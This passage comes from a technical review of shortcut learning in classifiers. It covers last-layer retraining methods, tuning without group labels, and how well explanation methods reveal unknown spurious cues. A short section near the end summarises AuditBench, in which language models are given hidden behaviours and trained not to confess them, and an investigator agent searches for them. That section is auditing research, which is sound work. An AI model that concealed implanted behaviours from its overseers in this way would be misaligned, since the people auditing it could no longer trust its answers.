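Σ_y f_y(x) ln[f_y(x) / g_y(x)],

where f_y(x) and g_y(x) are the two networks' probabilities for class y. If the final network gives an image a 90% chance of being a waterbird and the earlier one gives it 30%, the divergence is 0.79. For 95% and 90%, it is only 0.02. A person then supplies class labels for the selected examples, sometimes as few as 20, and training continues on the last layer with balanced classes.

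Selecting examples on which the two networks disagree works whichever network relies more on the shortcut. This matters on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the earlier network's errors don't reliably identify minority-group examples. On that dataset, selecting by disagreement gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 62.7% for selecting the final network's errors.

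But the results for random selection suggest that disagreement doesn't explain the whole gain. On CelebA, SELF beat class-balanced retraining by 10.2 points, and random selection beat it by 6.5, though the results for random selection varied widely between runs. On CivilComments, random selection did slightly better than disagreement. Disagreement helped most clearly on MNLI. LaBonte and colleagues also used group labels to choose n and the other settings.

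### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes on new data. Their method, AFR, trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training set. It then runs the other 20% through the network and records p̂_i, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of example i. The example's weight is

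μ_i = β_{y_i} exp(−γp̂_i) / Σ_j β_{y_j} exp(−γp̂_j),

where β_y is one divided by the number of examples of class y, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. The last layer's parameters φ start at their old values φ̂, and retraining minimises

Σ_i μ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i; φ) + λ‖φ − φ̂‖².

The second term limits how far the last layer moves from its old weights. With γ = 4.4, a waterbird with p̂ = 0.05 counts about 63 times as much as one with p̂ = 0.99. With γ = 0, only the class balancing remains.

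Unlike Just Train Twice, AFR can use a fully trained network, because the network was not trained on the held-out 20%. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the two minority groups received 46% of the total weight, although they make up about 5% of the images. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, 3.7 and 0.9 points higher than with Just Train Twice.

This approach is limited on CelebA because the group with the second-worst accuracy is 14 times larger than the worst one and gets most of the extra weight. With group-balanced weights on the same images, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to balance the groups using only the class label and the first network's predictions, but it failed. Any method that reweights CelebA using that information alone, including Just Train Twice, probably has the same limit. As with SELF, the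 researchers used group labels to choose the settings.

### Why retraining helps without group balance

LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on 95% of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. They reported worst-group accuracy up to 17 points higher than when they trained on all the data in one stage. The method worked on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments and used no group labels, even for choosing settings. They called the gain a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

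Two of the same researchers and several others returned to the question in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). They first hypothesised that retraining on held-out examples helps by avoiding the effects of neural collapse, in which a network's activations for all training examples of a class converge on the class average. Majority groups dominate that average, so the last layer would learn a biased rule. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, and retraining on them would tend towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which might treat the groups more equally.

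They tested each part of this explanation. To measure collapse, they used

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how activations vary within classes, Σ_B describes how the class averages vary, and † denotes a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would give zero. None of the four datasets reached it, even with more than three times the usual amount of training, and the values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The retrained layers had not reached the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Hill and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis.

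They next varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage and for retraining, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data fixed. They compared the results with those of a network trained on all the data in one stage. Retraining gave a significant gain only when the held-out set had a better group balance than the original training data, and a worse balance lowered accuracy. Retrained networks also performed much like networks trained in one stage with the same group ratio. The correlation between the worst-group accuracies of the two kinds of network averaged over 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MNLI.

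Retraining never clearly beat one-stage training when the datasets kept their natural group ratios and no class balancing was used. Hill and colleagues conclude that class-balanced retraining and AFR work mainly by indirectly improving the group balance. They attribute much of the "free lunch" on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. The one-stage networks had used a form of class balancing that harms them on those datasets.

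This explanation accounts for most, but not all, of the evidence. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues point to the evenly split validation images, but LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain when both parts came from the training set. In a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining beat every one-stage network by at least one standard deviation, perhaps because of the particular examples it used. Researchers also don't yet know how retraining on better-balanced data shifts weight between core and spurious features in a real network.

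### Class imbalance and wrong labels

How the classes are balanced can matter as much as whether they are balanced. Drawing rare-class examples more often, or giving them more weight in the loss, can make worst-group accuracy collapse during full training on CelebA and CivilComments. Discarding examples from the larger class avoids this but can remove scarce counterexamples. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, proposes combining the two approaches and reports consistent gains, but Zhang also worked on the Hill study, so this isn't independent support. Retraining only the last layer is less sensitive to the balancing method. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, it recovered the accuracy of the best class-balanced network even when the first stage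 had used a poor method.

Wrong labels do more harm to methods that select examples that a model misclassifies. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped labels in the Waterbirds retraining data in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. They tested the version of SELF that selects misclassified examples, and RAD, which gives extra weight to examples that a heavily regularised linear classifier misclassifies. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

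| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF, selecting errors | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after correcting labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Balancing with group labels | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |

SELF keeps the examples with the highest loss, which in a good network are mostly mislabeled. SELF's accuracy fell far below chance, which suggests that the last layer had learned the wrong labels. The correction replaces each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in activation space, which works because the classes form fairly separate clusters there. The original network had trained on correct labels, which made the test easier.

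Stromberg and colleagues did not test selection by disagreement. It should be less vulnerable to wrong labels because it doesn't use labels to choose examples, so wrong labels should be no more common in the selection than in the held-out set.

### What a gain reveals about the features

The accuracy after retraining is more informative than the size of the gain. In a two-class task, random guessing gets 50% in every group, so a network that starts near zero can gain almost 50 points without having learned the core feature. The table repeats the two-feature calculation with different amounts of noise in the bird activation.

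| Noise variance | Old weights (bird, background) | New weights | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20, 2.94 | 20, 0 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 4, 2.94 | 4, 0 | 64.5% | 92.1% |
| 8 | 0.25, 2.94 | 0.25, 0 | 0.0% | 63.8% |

The last row has the largest gain and the weakest core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on Waterbirds with a network that had not been pretrained on ImageNet. DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, but 53.9% is little better than guessing. On CelebA, also without pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.8% to 85.0%, which is much better evidence that the core feature was present and underused.

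High final accuracy can have other causes. Features from ImageNet training alone are good enough to reach 88.7% on Waterbirds, so training on the biased data may have contributed little. Correcting class imbalance can also produce a large gain, because a network that rarely predicts "blond" will do badly on blond men whether or not it uses gender.

A small gain is harder to interpret, as it could mean any of the following:

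- The network hardly relied on the cue, as in the first row of the table.
- It never learned the core feature well.
- The retraining data contained the same correlation as the training data, or balanced the groups for a different cue.
- The retraining examples were wrongly labeled, too few, or already familiar to the network. With only five group-labeled Waterbirds images, Qiu and colleagues found that DFR did worse than the original network.
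- The last layer could not separate the two features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network's last layer on images without their natural textures. On images where shape and texture conflicted, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

Testing the original network on inputs without the cue, such as birds on a plain grey background, helps distinguish the first two explanations from the rest. If the network does well on those inputs but badly in the minority groups, it has learned the core feature and the cue is causing its errors.

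### Looking for the cue in what changed

After retraining with AFR or SELF, someone without group labels can't measure worst-group accuracy and may see only that average accuracy has fallen. But they can look at the held-out images whose predictions changed. In the two-feature example with a noise variance of 0.5, about 82 of every 1,000 predictions would change if retraining removed the background weight completely, and only 14 of those changes would be corrections. Still, every image that switched to "waterbird" would show land, and every image that switched to "landbird" would show water, so a person could notice the background by comparing the two sets. The pattern would be less clear in practice, because these methods rarely balance the groups fully and may also change the weights of other features.

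Comparing the old and new weights can also suggest which activations to inspect. With two classes, the relevant weight for each activation is the difference between its weights for the two classes. If the new layer was trained on rescaled activations, as in DFR, each new weight must first be divided by that activation's original standard deviation. The two sets may also differ in overall size, so it helps to scale them to the same length. In the example, the old weights (4, 2.94) become (0.81, 0.59) and the new ones (4, 0) become (1, 0), so the background's weight drops to zero and the bird's rises slightly.

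AFR suits this comparison better than DFR because it penalises changes to the old weights. DFR trains the last layer from scratch, and its ℓ1 penalty may drop a useful activation merely because another one carries the same information. With either method, the activations whose weights changed most are only candidates that still need to be interpreted and confirmed. One of them may respond to both waves and white feathers.

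## Choosing settings and judging success without group labels

AFR, SELF and Just Train Twice train without group labels, but their developers used group labels to choose the settings, which required knowing the spurious feature in advance. Someone who doesn't know the feature has to choose settings by some other score.

### Just Train Twice with fewer labels, and with none

To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues chose the settings of Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO again, using average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

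| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, which Liu and colleagues had tuned for the worst group. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation, which help a network memorise the exceptions.

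The number of labels matters much less. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images, about 13 of them waterbirds on land), Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA it reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set (993 images, about nine of them blond men). LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still works well with 1% of the group labels they normally use for tuning. Labelling 119 backgrounds would take only a few minutes, so labelling effort isn't the main obstacle.

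### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, which requires only class labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Change is Hard*, which benchmarks 20 algorithms on 12 datasets using over 10,000 trained models. They used several scores to decide when to stop each training run, and compared the results with the stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows the average loss in worst-group accuracy, in points, for each score.

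| Score used to stop training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 10.2 |

These losses come only from choosing when to stop training. Choosing a method's other settings by worst-class accuracy can cause larger losses. In the same benchmark, Just Train Twice reached 70.0% on CelebA when the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set, although its results varied widely between runs. When they used worst-class accuracy on the validation set, it reached only 48.3%, while ordinary training reached 57.6% under the same rule. Retraining the last layer on class-balanced data did better, reaching 73.7% on CelebA and 89.0% on Waterbirds.

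The good results on Waterbirds also depend on its evenly split validation set. On a random portion of the training data, the background-only classifier would have a worst-class accuracy of 95% and would score higher than a classifier with 92% accuracy in all four groups.

CelebA's validation set keeps the natural proportions, and only 182 of its 3,056 blond people are men, so raising accuracy on blond men from 47% to 81% would raise accuracy on the blond class by only two points. Worst-class accuracy probably helps on CelebA mainly because blond is the rarer class, and a model that predicts "blond" more readily tends to do better on blond people of both genders.

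### Comparison with a biased model

Another substitute uses disagreement with a model that is known to be biased. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts the validation images by their true class y and by the class y_b that a biased classifier predicts. For a candidate model f, it computes

A(y, y_b) = the share of images with that pair of classes that f classifies correctly,

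and then takes either the mean or the minimum over all pairs. The minimum worked better for tasks with few classes. If the biased classifier used only the background, the four pairs on Waterbirds would be exactly the four groups, and the minimum would be the true worst-group accuracy.

A real biased classifier makes other errors too, and if mislabeled examples fill one of the pairs, models that reproduce the wrong labels score higher. In SELF, LaBonte and colleagues use disagreement to pick images for retraining, not to choose between the retrained models.

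*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) instead clusters the training images, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and treats the clusters as groups when choosing settings. This works only if the clusters separate images by the spurious feature, and the automatic clusters that Delzer and Bender made from attribution maps almost never did.

### EVaLS

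In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) retrain only the last layer and use a substitute for group labels in tuning. Their method, Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), starts from a network trained by ERM and a held-out set with class labels.

1. Split the held-out images at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
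2. Run the network on the retraining part. From each class, take the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest.
3. Divide the selection part into two "environments" in which the spurious correlation should differ in strength, then divide each environment by class.
4. Train a new last layer on the images from step 2, once for each combination of k and the strength of an ℓ1 penalty.
5. Keep the layer with the best worst-environment accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of the subsets from step 3.

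The second step tries to balance the groups. High-loss images come disproportionately from minority groups and low-loss images from majority groups. If 80% of the high-loss images and 10% of the low-loss ones belong to the minority, a set with equal numbers of each is 45% minority. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that some choice of cut-offs gives an exact balance if the network's scores are normally distributed in each group and vary more in the minority group. The scores did vary more in the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. But the proof allows different numbers of high-loss and low-loss images, whereas EVaLS takes k of each, so the balance is only approximate.

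For the third step, EVaLS uses environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), a method from 2021. EIIL gives each image i a probability q_i of belonging to an environment and adjusts these probabilities to maximise the size of the gradient

∂/∂w (1/N) Σ q_i ℓ(w f(x_i), y_i), evaluated at w = 1.

Here f(x_i) is the network's output, and w is a number that scales all outputs. Increasing w lowers the loss on images where the shortcut works and raises it on images where the shortcut fails, so separating the two kinds of image makes the gradient large. With two classes, an image whose correct class leads by a margin m contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to the gradient, which is −0.03 for a margin of 5 and +4.97 for a margin of −5. The division therefore depends mostly on the network's errors, and confidently correct images have little influence on it.

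The environments don't have to match the groups, but the proportions of the groups must differ between environments. Suppose one candidate classifies 95% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70% on land, while another gets 90% and 88%. If 60% of the waterbirds in one environment are on land and 10% in the other, the candidates' worst-environment accuracies are 80.0% and 88.8%, so EVaLS selects the second. If 10% are on land in both environments, the accuracies are 92.5% and 89.8%, so it selects the first, which relies more on the background.

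On Waterbirds, the minority share differed between environments by 16.6 percentage points in one class and 50.5 in the other. On CelebA, the differences were only 3.6 and 14.1 points. Yang and colleagues, who developed SPARE, had also found that EIIL's groups on CelebA follow hair colour more than gender.

### Results on known and unknown correlations

The table gives worst-group accuracy. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the label. The training and validation sets have group labels for only one of these two cues, but the test groups are defined by both.

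| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS | – | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS with worst-group selection | tuning | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| AFR | tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| DFR | retraining, tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |

EVaLS performed almost as well when its settings were chosen by worst-environment accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for the loss-based balancing, though, because LaBonte and colleagues did about as well there without any balancing. CelebA is a better test, and EVaLS did much better there than their class-balanced retraining.

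Worst-environment accuracy works better for some methods than for others. When Ghaznavi and colleagues used it to tune AFR, worst-group accuracy fell to 82.6% on Waterbirds and 72.5% on CelebA. The results also depend on how the environments are formed. Separating the network's correct predictions from its errors lowered EVaLS's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 48.4%, which Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute to errors caused by wrong labels or corrupted images.

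The EVaLS paper doesn't apply the full method to CivilComments or MNLI. In the classes it reports for those datasets, the minority share differed between environments by less than two percentage points. Measuring that difference required group labels, so someone who doesn't know the spurious cue has no direct way to check whether EVaLS would fail on their dataset.

To test methods on an unknown correlation, Ghaznavi and colleagues made images with a vehicle or an animal in the top half and a digit or a piece of clothing in the bottom half, coloured red or green. The label depends only on the top half. The type of object in the bottom half matches the label in 75% of images, and methods can use group labels for it. The colour matches the label in 85%, 90% or 95% of images, and no method receives group labels for it. Worst-group accuracy takes both cues into account.

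| Method | Colour matches in 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.3% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| DFR with labels for the known cue | 70.7% | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| EVaLS tuned with those labels | 70.1% | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| EVaLS | 73.0% | 67.1% | 51.2% |

So labels for one cue can steer the repair towards that cue and away from the other. But with the strongest colour correlation, EVaLS was barely better than guessing in its worst group, and its average accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 95.4% for ERM. With the two weaker correlations, EVaLS beat the version tuned with labels, but by less than its results varied between runs. Like Just Train Twice, EVaLS doesn't identify the cue.

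### How many minority examples are enough

Accuracy measured on a small group is unreliable, even with perfect group labels. Delzer and Bender's validation sets mostly had two images per minority group, so measured accuracy on those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets both images right 36% of the time. If someone tried 20 such models with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly score 100%.

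Suppose one model's true accuracy in the group is 60% and another's is 80%. With two images, the better model scores higher 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. The table shows how the comparison becomes more reliable with more images, assuming that errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties.

| Minority examples | Smallest possible step in accuracy | Chance of choosing the better model |
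|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 66% |
| 10 | 10 points | about 84% |
| 30 | 3.3 points | about 96% |
| 80 | 1.25 points | over 99% |

Showing that the two models really differ takes more data than choosing between them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of minority examples is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78,

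or about 80. Between 30 and 40 would be enough if the better model got every image right that the worse one did, because both models are tested on the same images.

A random sample with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set would need about 6,850 images to include 80 waterbirds on land, which is more than the whole training set contains. Once a search has suggested the background as a cue, looking specifically for photographs of waterbirds on land takes much less work.

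Even when worst-group accuracy is reliable, it can rise while precision falls. On CelebA, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that DFR with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.4%. But precision in the worse class, presumably blond, fell from 76.4% to 63.2%, so more than a third of the model's predictions of that class were wrong.

### Checking a claim to need no group labels

- Find the score that the researchers used to choose the stopping epoch, the weighting and the final checkpoint. If it was worst-group accuracy, they used group labels.
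- Check whether thresholds or ranges of settings came from earlier experiments on a dataset with a known cue.
- Look up the group counts in the held-out data to see whether someone had already balanced them.
- Count the examples in the smallest validation and test groups. With fewer than about 80, treat a 20-point difference with caution.
- Make sure that the researchers tuned the baseline by the same score as the new method.
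- If they left out some datasets, ask whether someone without group labels could have known to do so.

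## Do these methods reveal shortcuts that nobody had anticipated?

In most tests of these methods, the researchers knew the cue in advance, and Spurious Correlation Removal measures only how well a method removes a labeled cue. Unexpected finds, such as the aeroplane borders that SpRAy revealed and the bird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues found among principal components, are better evidence that the methods can reveal shortcuts nobody had anticipated. But these finds don't show how many shortcuts the same searches missed, or whether people could have found the borders and feeders without these methods.

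### What a fair test needs

A fair test of discovery needs:

- a model that relies on a known cue, which the researchers have confirmed by changing that cue in the input
- searchers who don't know what the cue is or which models rely on one
- comparable models that don't rely on the cue, to count false alarms
- a control group that examines the same models without the method

Tests of these methods need to include models without shortcuts, because a method can make people suspicious of every model. Suppose one model in five has a shortcut, and people using the method reject 80% of those models and 40% of the clean ones. Out of 100 models, they would reject 16 with a shortcut and 32 without, so two in three rejections would be wrong.

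The control group matters because people can find some cues just by looking at the data. Anyone who looked through enough PASCAL VOC horse photographs could have noticed the source tags without an attribution map.

Searchers should also have to name the cue, since they might correctly reject a model for a mistaken reason. If they name something other than the planted cue, such as the black bar in the Camelyon17 images, that answer would need its own test.

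### Certifying that a model relies on a cue

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that planted three cues in images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate a child's stage of growth from an X-ray of the hand, to grade arthritis in X-rays of the knee, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each altered training set, the cue appeared with only one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

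To certify that a network f had learned the cue, they used a spurious score. For images x without the cue, it is

P(f(x with the cue added) = j | f(x) ≠ j),

where j is the class that the cue went with in training. Suppose a network assigns 400 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag moves 360 of them to "pre-puberty". The score is 360/400 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

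Many real networks would fall between these thresholds. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' ERM network was 26 percentage points less accurate for landbirds on water than for landbirds on land, so changing the background would presumably change its answer for about a quarter of landbird images. A shortcut with that much effect is worth finding, but it is probably harder to spot than one that affects nearly every answer.

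### Attribution maps with and without the cue

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | spurious network on images with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | the map points to the cue |
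| Cause for concern | spurious and normal networks, both on images without the cue | the spurious network looks normal, so the searcher gets no warning |
| False alarm | normal and spurious networks, both on images with the cue | the normal network looks as if it used the cue |

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the cue. The next table shows results for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients backwards through the network. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave results similar to the plain gradient's.

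| Task and cue | Map | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands, tag | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, tag | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, tag | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur | Gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | – |
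| Hands, blur | Guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |

Someone who already suspected the tag and looked at tagged images would see it in the maps. The blurred background was much harder to see, and no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks.

The false alarms are more troubling, because on the dog photographs the gradient map matched the tag slightly better in networks that ignored it (0.76) than in networks that relied on it (0.71). A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut until someone tests the network by adding or removing the tag.

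The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. But 0.37 counts as weak similarity on their scale, so the two kinds of network produced different maps for untagged hands. The tag may not have caused those differences, because two clean networks trained from different random seeds might differ just as much. Someone checking a single network for shortcuts couldn't make this comparison.

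### Concepts and influential training images

The team also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, and a linear classifier finds the concept's vector. For the hand X-rays, the concepts included six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine.

TCAV can help confirm a shortcut only if the user already suspects it. When the team supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on them, but it failed on the blur. When the team compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

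ACE, an automatic method related to TCAV, avoids this requirement by cutting images into segments and clustering them into concepts. In the team's check, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. CRAFT takes its concepts from regular patches instead of segments, so this failure doesn't directly apply to it.

The third kind of explanation uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the loss on a given test image. For a tagged test image, more of the most influential training images carried the tag when the network relied on it. The searcher still had to choose a tagged test image and notice the tag. Influence functions could also give false reassurance. When the network relied on the tag, a larger share of the influential images came from the test image's own class, which someone might take as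 a sign of a healthy network.

### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw explanations, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

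| Shown to participants | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who hadn't been told about spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 without one. Adebayo and colleagues didn't consider this a conclusive rejection. Among people who had been told, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the model.

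SmoothGrad and TCAV did seem to convey some useful information. Uninformed participants who saw either type of explanation rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models by a point, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

A median of 3 doesn't show that anyone had noticed the cue, and one point on a five-point scale is a small difference. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Experts with more time might do better, as the researcher who inspected 10,000 principal components for Neuhaus and colleagues did.

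The study tested single maps, not clusters of maps. Someone using SpRAy would look at many images together, including any with the cue, and might notice a tag that recurred in the same spot. But the false-alarm results suggest that a tag could also form a cluster in a network that ignores it, although the team didn't test layer-wise relevance propagation, the method SpRAy mostly uses. A blind test of SpRAy would have to show people clusters from both spurious and clean networks.

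### Signals in the maps that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticize the similarity measures after testing them on artificial heatmaps for a toy task with a planted stripe. One set of heatmaps marked exactly the right region, and the other was pure noise. The known-cue measure was 1.000 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.965 for the noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 and 0.996, respectively. Similarity between images can be almost useless for judging an explanation, at least for simple pictures like these.

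The Explainer Divergence Score was proposed as a way to replace the human searcher with a classifier. For each planted cue, the experiment used 100 networks trained to the point of relying on it and 100 that didn't rely on it. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to decide which kind of network had produced each explanation from the remaining 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this task, where chance is 50%.

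The networks classified shapes in two sets of synthetic images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Images and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
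| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of these scores are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98.4% accurate even on heatmaps for images that didn't contain the cue or belong to its class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. They conclude that explanations contain much information about spurious cues, but often in a form that people can't perceive.

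This is a partial reply to Adebayo and colleagues. It shows that the information exists, but the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same cue it was looking for. Someone who has only one network and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can't train such a classifier. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on altered images, which would help it identify the network without revealing the shortcut. A better test of discovery would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on the square and test it on networks that rely on the stripe.

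### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (2026) uses a similar design for language models. Its developers used several training techniques to implant hidden behaviours in 56 models, and trained the models not to confess to them. An investigator agent, a language model that plans and runs its own tests, searched for the behaviours with different sets of tools. Because the agent stayed the same, comparing its success rates shows how much each set of tools contributes.

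The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs. The behaviours were easier to find in models that learned them from synthetic documents than in models that learned them from demonstrations. They were harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess them.

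Some tools that did well in separate tests didn't improve the agent's results. This is a reason to be cautious about scores such as Spurious Correlation Removal, which rate a sparse autoencoder without anyone using it to search for shortcuts.

The results only partly apply to shortcuts. A hidden behaviour shows up when a prompt triggers it, so trying a wide variety of prompts is a natural way to look for it. A classifier with a shortcut is correct on most ordinary inputs, and new inputs expose the shortcut only if some of them break the correlation it relies on. Examining internals may therefore be relatively more useful for finding shortcuts, particularly with data like the Bias in Bios training set, which has no counterexamples. On the other hand, ordinary classifiers aren't trained to conceal their shortcuts. The finding also covers white-box tools as a group, so inspecting SAE latents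 could be more or less useful than the average.

### Two shortcuts in the same dataset

A test with a single planted cue can't show whether a search would stop too early. Many datasets have several spurious features, and a person who finds one may assume there are no others. To study this problem, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) created the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. It has two cues, the background and the object beside the car. For example, an alley and a fireplug are urban cues, and a forest road and a cow are country cues. Ghaznavi and colleagues later tested EVaLS on UrbanCars.

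In training, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The table shows how many points accuracy falls below the average, weighted by the training proportions, when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

| Method | Baseline accuracy | Drop, background mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
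|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
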